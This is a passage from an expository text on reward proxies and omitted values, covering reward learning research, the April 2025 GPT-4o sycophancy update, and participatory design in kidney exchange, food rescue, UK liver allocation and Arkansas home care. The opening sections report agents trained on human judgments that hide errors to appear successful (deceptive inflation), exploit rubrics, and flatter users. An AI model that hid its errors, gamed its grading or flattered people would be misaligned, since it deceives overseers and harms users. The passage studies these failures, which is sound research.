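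Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A suspicious judge creates the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did the work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. They prove that if the situation fully determines what the judge sees, and training on the judge's choices produces an agent that isn't truly optimal, the agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

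A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could correct for some of this. In four small simulations, the correction led the agent to the best action in three, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the judge's choices. A reward model that puts an enormous value on succeeding with errors hidden fits those choices just as well as the correct one. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, so someone has to look at more than the log at least some of the time, or find a reliable way to question the agent about what it did.

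### Valuing a step for what it leads to

Judges also have to guess about things that haven't happened yet. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The assistant can't tell from her choice which is true, so it doesn't know whether a healthier ice cream would please her.

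Mistaking a means for an end can have very bad results. In the researchers' model, an agent waits for an opportunity, does an unpleasant chore when one arrives, collects a prize and goes back to waiting. Suppose the wait lasts 50 steps on average, the chore gives a reward of -1 and the prize a reward of 20. An agent that always moves on gets a reward of 19 every 52 steps on average, or about 0.37 per step.

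Human judges like to see the agent doing the chore, because they know the prize comes next. Suppose the reward model therefore makes one small error, scoring the chore +1 instead of −1. With these scores, an agent that moves on collects 21 every 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, but one that stays at the chore forever collects 1 per step. The trained agent will stay there and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

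Marklund and colleagues prove that standard training can produce this error. If judges compare single steps from the same starting point and choose by what they expect to follow, the reward model learns to score each state by its whole expected future. The error is most dangerous when the goal is rarely reached and the agent can repeat a step toward it as often as it likes. An earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge met both conditions. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder.

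The researchers also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually for longer. A reward model trained on transcripts of good therapy might reward each short success. Since a cured patient would no longer have these successes, the AI therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A provider would probably notice and fix this fault, but the example shows how a reward model can give more reward for steps towards a cure than for the cure itself.

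### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Written criteria avoid some of these problems, because they at least state what the reward is for. In fields such as medicine, developers now often write a rubric for each question, a checklist of weighted criteria. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

A rubric can fail even when it includes every relevant criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric about a drug gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous interaction, and 2 points each for the dose, the side effects, storage and advice to see a pharmacist. An answer with only the warning and the dose gets 7 points out of 13, while one with everything except the warning gets 8. This is a tradeoff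 proxy. One repair is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets them all.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two other faults: a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that lacks something important. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. To find grading errors, they compared the training grader with a panel of three leading models applying the same rubrics. With a weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

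To test the rubrics, the researchers had the panel of judges compare answers from the model before and after training with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise, 1.10 less relevant and 0.85 less factually correct.

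Across the rubrics' 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to content that should be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. Experts can list the facts a good answer needs more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "presence" criteria to meeting 42.5%, but the share of "absence" criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

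The same judges reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so grading errors can't be the main explanation. The missing penalties are a plausible cause, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether adding them restored quality. Their judges were also language models, which may have common preferences that doctors or patients don't share.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tried to find missing criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, looks for differences the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria. The researchers prove that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so finding the most heavily weighted ones first should help most.

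The additions included using evidence, being practical and not listing too much. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 46.4% with human-written rubrics to 55.0%. But when adjusted for answer length, the same model's win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. The method can also miss criteria, because its instructions allow only those based on one of the two answers. If both answers to a question about a drug ignore its price, price won't become a criterion.

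*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random set of criteria at each step so that the model doesn't keep optimising the same checklist. This may make the model fixate less on the checklist, but it can't add a criterion that nobody has thought of.

### Describing what preference data reward

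When people only choose between answers, they don't state their criteria, so researchers have to infer them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that uses language models to turn a set of choices into written principles. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the reward model itself from features that people can interpret, so a developer can trace a score to the features it rewards.

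*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to seven widely used datasets. A program finds recurring differences ("features") between paired answers, such as whether one uses emojis, and a language model describes each feature in words. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length equal. Predicting the preferred answer from an average of four features per pair achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some judges had written reasons for their choices, which were not given to the program. At least one of the four features matched 60.4% of those reasons, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the others.

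In data from LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests. Researchers reversed the verdict on up to 1,000 pairs of answers involving such refusals and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, and it did no worse on other tasks.

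In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. Hostility to the environment was an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the judges described themselves as politically left or centre. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model trained on the choices could still learn to penalise any mention of it, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

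These methods can reveal which qualities judges favored in a dataset, but they can't detect preferences about values that never varied in it. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, the choices can't show what religious people would have preferred. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset could measure from the ones judges express, and developers can check the former before paying judges. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 models, pairs differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question. In a dataset whose makers had asked a single model for answers with "diverse values", the pairs differed more in substance, though both sets of judges had received the same instructions.

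### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

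OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable results over the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

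The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

As with health spending and health need, the failure can be described in two ways. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, so it was a bad proxy if OpenAI wanted to know whether the answer did them good. Alternatively, approval measured fairly well whether people enjoyed the conversation, which also matters to them, but it omitted their long-term welfare.

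OpenAI's explanation is based on the weights. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With a 10% weight on thumbs ratings, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. With equal weights, the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever thumbs ratings get more than a third of the weight, even though neither signal has become less accurate. Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, which is consistent with this explanation, but it also reversed all the other changes, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

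The diagnosis affects what OpenAI should do next. If the weights were wrong, it can adjust them and test for sycophancy before each launch, as it has promised. If the objective omits long-term welfare, a sycophancy test will catch one way of harming users but won't show whether those who took the chatbot's advice were better off a month later. Hardly any users know this when they press the thumbs-up button, so collecting more ratings won't provide that information.

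Users supplied the faulty signal by rewarding agreeable answers, and they liked the new model in tests, but their feedback after the release helped reveal the fault. OpenAI doesn't say how much it relied on that feedback compared with its internal signals. Users may not have changed their minds, because a thumbs-up rates only a single answer. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may have no reason to object, but they can see the problem once the chatbot has praised their next four plans just as warmly.

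## Asking affected people in advance what matters

Users can give a thumbs-up only after the chatbot has answered. To find an omission before it does harm, designers can ask people what matters while still planning the system. What they learn depends heavily on how they ask. If a lender asks Ruth whether income should count for more than the length of her credit history, her answer may help it set the weights, but the lender won't learn about her rent. If it asks what a lender ought to know about her, she'll probably mention her rent first.

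Affected people can reveal that something is missing only if they are asked an open question about what belongs on the list. A closed question, which asks them to weigh a fixed list, can correct a proxy that gets the tradeoffs between listed items wrong. Many projects ask both kinds of question, but they can leave things people raised in answer to the open one off the list they use for the closed one.

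### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked members of the public how to choose when several sets tie for the most transplants.

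A hundred people recruited online first answered an open question, each naming four facts about a patient that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded any that the American kidney exchange already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
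|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, where people can control it (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health in general | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept only the top three, because support dropped sharply after those. A new group of 289 people then chose between pairs of invented patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the patient with the opposite profile in 6%. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into scores, which the algorithm then used to break ties.

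In simulations, the new and old algorithms each found a match for about 62% of pairs, but the new one matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed the results. If exact weights matter so little, choosing what goes on the list probably deserves more of the effort.

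Eighteen people in the first group had thought of dependents, such as small children. The profiles shown to the second group didn't mention dependents, so choices between them couldn't show that people care about this. The concern may still have influenced the results. Someone who assumed that a 30-year-old was more likely to have a child at home might have favoured the younger patient for the child's sake. The model would have attributed this preference to age, as the omitted-variable formula predicts, and a childless 30-year-old would have benefited.

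Open questions miss things too. Freedman and colleagues point out that the answers show only what came to mind. Nine people said a criminal record should count, but perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly. The question had also given age as an example, which probably helped age rank first in the table. Small groups can easily miss rare ideas. An idea that occurs to 6% of people, as a patient's attitude did here, has a 46% chance of coming up in a group of ten and a 95% chance in a group of fifty.

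The survey also partly shows how the public's list differs from the experts'. The formula that a committee had set for the American exchange already considered factors such as which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had once donated an organ. A report had also proposed adding antibodies that make a patient hard to match and earlier swaps that failed. Most of the public's categories in the table were missing from the formula because the researchers had discarded the ones it contained. For the same reason, the table can't show how much of the committee's list the public would have thought of unprompted. It also doesn't settle which of the public's additions are real omissions. For example, nine people wanted a criminal record to count and four objected.

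No real exchange changed its rules because of the study. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in practice and say that a real exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons.

### Deciding who gets surplus food

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, takes unsold food from shops and other donors and finds volunteers to drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients.

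The researchers drew the factors from earlier interviews, in which people most often mentioned the distance between donor and recipient. People also mentioned the income of those served, their access to fresh food, the size of the organisation, how regularly it received donations and how fast it could hand the food out. The researchers kept the eight factors that came up most often and had reliable data: travel time, organisation size, food access, income, poverty rate, time since the last donation, number of recent donations and type of food. They dropped speed of distribution, perhaps for lack of data. They also left out addresses and the type of organisation, because these might hint at clients' race, age or gender and invite prejudice.

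Each participant then built a model of their own views by choosing one recipient from each of 40 or 50 invented pairs. Many also wrote explicit scoring rules and picked whichever model represented them better. For each donation, the 23 resulting models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also suggested how to divide the votes, on average giving 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

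The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all.

| | Staff's decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

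The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without making drives longer. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking people, because staff had tended to pick recipients they had used recently, and any algorithm would break that habit. Choosing at random gave a Gini index of 32. A better test would compare the participants' algorithm with one that experts had designed from the same data. The researchers had connected their tool to the charity's software, but according to *WeBuildAI*, putting it into service was the next step.

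The clients who eat the food took part in the earlier interviews but didn't build models, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought clients knew too little about the deliveries to judge the tradeoffs. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. A client who works late might have asked whether the pantry would still be open when she got there, which none of the eight factors covers.

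The exercise corrected the charity staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers' models gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One employee wondered whether complaints had misled her: "I think you end up hearing from the people who care."

### Workshops that change the question

Asking people to list factors assumes that the system's purpose is already settled. *Community based system dynamics* starts before that, by having people draw a diagram of what they think causes what. An arrow from one variable to another shows that a change in the first raises or lowers the second. In a lending diagram, a higher average credit score leads to more loans and so to more borrowers. Their repayments raise the average score, and their defaults lower it. The group can then turn the diagram into a simulation to see how these feedback loops change the variables over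 time.

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) proposed the method for machine learning in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. They argue that the developers of the hospital software that used spending to measure need would probably have avoided the mistake if Black patients had helped to frame the task. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Proving the fault took records on tens of thousands of patients, but anyone who knows someone who avoids doctors when ill has reason to doubt that spending measures need. The patients would have had to know that the label was spending, though, and would have had nothing to object to if a workshop had discussed only "health risk".

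Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, describe a small trial in which they held four video calls between September 2019 and January 2020 with people who had attended a conference on data and Black communities. Eight people took part, two to six on each call. The organisers proposed to study how accurately an algorithm detects a disease. On the first call, participants replaced this with the share of people with the disease who get effective treatment. They also asked the organisers to separate missed diagnoses from false alarms, which do different kinds of harm.

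Participants then added a community's memory of deaths it blames on poor care, which a data scientist would have been unlikely to find in a medical record. They said such deaths reduce trust, and that people with less trust are slower to seek screening, treatment or a second opinion. The organisers built this into the simulation, assuming from participants' own experience that people take twice as long to forget a death as to forget a success.

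With these additions, a campaign that raised screening by 15% increased the share of Black patients treated by only about 2%. The simulated algorithm also appeared to work better for Black patients than for white patients, although it actually worked worse. Suppose a test misses a disease in 20 of every 100 white patients who have it and 30 of every 100 Black patients who have it. If 80% of the missed white patients come back when their symptoms get worse, but only 40% of the missed Black patients do, the developer will learn of 16 missed white patients and 12 missed Black patients. A developer who collected new data until the test seemed good enough would stop too early for the patients it served worst.

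These results depend on the group's assumptions, and no hospital or company changed a system in response. But the calls changed the target, which reweighting the original variables could not have done.

### When a correction doesn't fit

People often notice that something matters only when they see it go wrong. A robot can use this if its software can detect when a person's correction concerns a variable missing from its objective. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes such a method for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table.

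Suppose the software scores each path by only two features, the tilt of the cup and the length of the route. A person pushes the arm away from a laptop. Normally the software would adjust its weights until the new path scored better than the old one. But the push left the tilt unchanged and made the route longer, so the new path can score better only if the weights reflect a preference for long routes.

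The software assumes that people choose a path with a probability proportional to e^(*βR*), where *R* is the path's score and *β* measures how well the known features explain what people do. If *β* is 0, people seem to choose at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose the path with the highest score. Suppose there are only two paths, and the new one scores one point lower. A push toward the new one has a probability of about 5% if *β* is 3, but 50% if *β* is 0, so observing the push multiplies the odds that *β* is 0 rather than 3 by about ten. When the estimate of *β* falls below a set threshold, the software stops adjusting the weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

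To teach the robot a missing feature, the person guides its arm several times from a place where the feature is strong, such as right above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. Every point on the way should have more of the feature than the points after it, so a movement recorded at 20 points gives 190 comparisons. A neural network uses these comparisons to learn a feature with values from 0 to 1. The software adds this feature to its list, returns to the original push and updates the weights.

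Bobu and colleagues found that this took much less human input than learning from demonstrations of the whole task, and that the results generalized better to new situations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can also teach a feature by moving objects around the robot. The teaching still takes work, and in an experiment in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a simulated person gave ten of these guided movements for each missing feature. A newer method in that experiment did better whenever a feature was missing.

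A low *β* shows that the known features don't explain the push, but a clumsy push can also lower *β*. The person must know what they were correcting and show it, and the robot must be able to sense the feature. In the main experiments, the network received only the positions of the joints and objects and the angle of the hand, so a person couldn't have taught it that the motor was too loud.

A related method covers what people fail to show. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who demonstrates how to carry the cup and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the distance, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The software compares how much each feature varies in her demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a robot pursues that feature or ignores it. If the variation is suspiciously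 wide, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a prompt than without guidance. But the robot can ask only about features already on its list, so this is still a closed question, though a better one.

Lenders could also use this idea. If loan officers keep overriding a model in ways that no weighting of income and debt can explain, they probably know about something that the model leaves out.

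### Choices that hide what people want

Until San Francisco voted in 2018 to redesign its school assignment system, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places based on their rankings. Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and studied district documents to find out why the system had failed to reduce segregation (*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, 2020).

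One reason was that the rankings reflected what families could manage as well as what they wanted. Suppose a mother without a car can choose between a weak school nearby and a strong one an hour away by bus. She ranks the nearby school first and gets it, but she wanted a strong school nearby, which wasn't on the list. A council of African American parents had asked the district for strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, but the enrolment form had no place for such a request. Robertson and Salehi note that schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

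An algorithm that learns from such choices may draw the wrong conclusion. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. In the worst of the paper's simulations, the robot was wrong about which options a person had, and so inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. A school district that ignored the missing bus could similarly conclude that poorer parents care less about academic quality.

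Robertson and Salehi suggest asking families how much they care about distance, language programmes and other features, and letting them debate which features to include. This would reveal more than a ranking, but it would require more from parents who already struggle to find the time.

How designers ask people what matters can also change their answers. One volunteer in the food project sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing his rules that size shouldn't matter. An employee stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she chose between pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model based on her choices. Another participant kept his rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though they predicted only 76% of his later choices and the model trained on his earlier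 choices predicted 90%. These are only a few people, but they show that someone may not endorse a model that predicts their choices well.

Asking people again would give them a chance to notice such conflicts, but this seems to be rare. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on self-described participatory AI projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

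### Whether participation changes anything

The same review supports the main criticism of participatory design, that organisations consult people about details after deciding what matters. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds, the choices where the omissions discussed here arise. None let them decide against using AI, although a project that dropped AI would be unlikely to produce a paper on AI design.

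Critics use the term "pseudo-participation" for exercises in which people only pick from or comment on ready-made options. Sloane and others, as summarised by Delgado and colleagues, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A company can use people's labour or opinions without giving them any power over the result. Birhane and others say there is no agreed minimum standard for judging such exercises, so an organisation can call almost anything participation. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, argue that the governance of new technology often gives marginalised communities little power to deal with harms before they happen.

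The choice of participants can itself cause omissions. Project leaders picked them in 74 of the 80 projects, and in 47 they relied on their own assumptions about people's backgrounds. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that their team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it most wanted to help. Another, who worked on a social welfare system, said that the children it affected were stakeholders too but had no say, because the law doesn't let them make decisions.

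Defenders reply that the alternative is usually a system designed without any outside advice. One practitioner admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought two hours was better than nothing. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young makes the stronger claim that affected people direct developers towards problems that people actually face. The disease workshops fit this description, since a handful of people on a video call replaced the question the organisers had brought.

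Both sides are partly right, because omissions differ in what it takes to repair them. Two hours with Ruth might persuade a lender to use rent records, since it would profit from them, but probably wouldn't persuade it to turn down profitable loans that hurt borrowers. Participants need some power over the decision when the organisation gains from the omission, and according to the review they seldom have it.

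### Public input on a chatbot's rules

AI developers have begun to consult the public on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed answers to prompts about sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. So participants influenced the written rules, but OpenAI made the final decisions and was less willing to change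 the highest-ranking rules.

The rules may leave out more than the 80% figure suggests. As OpenAI acknowledges, training on human preferences had probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the rules. The model might therefore have agreed with participants on points that the rules don't cover.

The exercise combined closed and open questions. Participants could raise a new consideration in their explanations or their own criteria, but only in response to prompts that OpenAI had chosen. They also judged each answer on its own, so their rankings, like thumbs ratings, couldn't show how months of flattering replies affect someone's judgment.

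OpenAI also had to turn thousands of comments into general rules. It tried using a reasoning model for this and compared the results with those of a researcher who read the comments. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. Something can therefore be left out of the rules even after people have pointed to it. The obvious safeguard is to show participants the proposed rules and ask whether anything is missing, but OpenAI didn't do this.

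## Complaints, appeals and lawsuits that exposed an omission

A British patient group pointed out the main omission in a new liver transplant score three years before the health service introduced it, but the omission was still there ten years after the warning. In other cases, people learned that a formula existed only when they lost something because of it. They then had to complain, appeal or sue, often without knowing what the formula contained.

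### Younger patients and the UK liver score

Since March 2018, the UK has offered many donated livers first to the adult on the waiting list selected by a national formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the formula's two aims as increasing the years of life gained from transplants and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

The formula uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long the patient would live with the liver and without it. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver. But both predictions stop at five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the designers seem to have chosen this limit because they had no data for a longer period.

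The score counts only the first five years, so it is a subset proxy. The table shows median predictions based on patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit. The two age groups were equally ill by an older measure of severity.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

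Five years is 1,826 days, so both groups come close to the maximum after a transplant. Nearly all of the difference in scores comes from how soon patients would die without one. Suppose the younger patient would live 30 years with a new liver and the older patient 12. The transplant would then add about 28 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older one, which would reverse the ranking.

The patient group saw this in 2015 without any such figures, using only the designers' description of what the score would predict. It told the health service that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. It also said the score left out the fact that younger patients have had less time to build a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues don't know why the warning had no effect, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the age bias was.

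Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, discovered the score by accident. The health service told her repeatedly that she wouldn't understand it. She had no way to appeal, and her doctors couldn't override the result. A surgeon who had studied the score had built an online calculator with his team. When Meredith found it, she saw how heavily the formula favoured older patients. The *Financial Times* published her story in November 2023.

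Another fault in the formula was corrected sooner. The formula predicted that, other things being equal, patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it, so for three years patients with cancer were rarely offered a liver. The error resembles the low predicted risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. The formula treats patients with and without cancer separately, so the problem wasn't visible in the coefficients, and someone had to simulate a population of patients to find it. An update in October 2022 corrected the cancer fault but kept the five-year limit.

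*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, without worse survival after transplants. The later record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Neither comparison could reveal the omission, because a death at 30 counts the same as a death at 70 in both.

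The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) again asked the health service to give more weight to the years beyond the fifth. Late that year, the health service's statisticians were still helping to evaluate changes arising from a formal review, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR*.

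### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas gave people little chance to object before it changed how it allocated home care in 2016. Its proposed rule didn't mention that a formula would replace nurses' judgement, according to Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*.

The programme pays for aides to help about 8,000 disabled or elderly people with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. A nurse used to decide how many hours each person needed. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions under the new system, but a formula sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The formula used only about 60 of the answers. State officials called this more objective and said the old system had invited favouritism.

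Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, lost 24 of his 56 weekly hours, though his condition hadn't changed. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours.

Recipients knew they were getting less help despite being no healthier, but they didn't know why. Nurses told them that the computer had decided. Senior officials later testified that they couldn't explain the formula and didn't know of anyone in the department who could. Individual appeals exposed little, since only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, most of them on procedural grounds. A lawsuit exposed more, as *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes.

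Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law firm, sued in May 2016, and the state had to hand over the formula. Kevin De Liban, the firm's lawyer on the case, began listing "algorithmic absurdities", such as an assessor's record that an amputee had no foot problems. At the trial in October, De Liban questioned Brant Fries, the president of interRAI, the research network that had designed the formula. He asked Fries to work out which group Ethel Jacobs belonged in. Jacobs was an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease whose hours the state had tried to cut from 46 to 35.

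The state's lawyer admitted that the department had used the wrong calculation and said it would restore her hours. The company that ran the software had installed a version of the formula that left out problems related to diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

Recipients could not have learned this from their own experience. People with diabetes knew their hours had gone down, but many people without diabetes had lost hours too. The trial, about eight months after Jacobs's assessment, exposed the fault because it brought together the formula, a real case and someone who could do the calculation.

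Experts who have the formula can still disagree about whether an omission is a fault. Fries called the choice between the versions with and without diabetes a "very, very marginal call", and New York uses the one without it. Yet in his own report to the state, he estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of recipients and rated the version with diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas. The software company accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its error.

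Correcting both faults would have left open the larger question of whether recipients got enough hours of care. The formula determines how much care one group gets relative to another, but the state sets the number of hours for each group. Officials admitted in court documents that they had lost the data behind those numbers. Many recipients complained mainly that they didn't have enough help to live on. If the state gave their welfare too little weight against cost, a missing diagnosis would not explain that shortage.

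The first ruling found that the state hadn't adequately explained the cut to Jacobs's hours, so officials rewrote their notices and resumed cutting hours. Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court because the state hadn't properly notified the public of the new system. The plaintiffs said the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order protecting them.

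Disabled people also testified to legislators. A subcommittee still approved the state's revised rules, but its chairman told the witnesses that this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The state stopped using the formula after 2018. Under its replacement, 30% of people on the programme were ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit over cuts and terminations, Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

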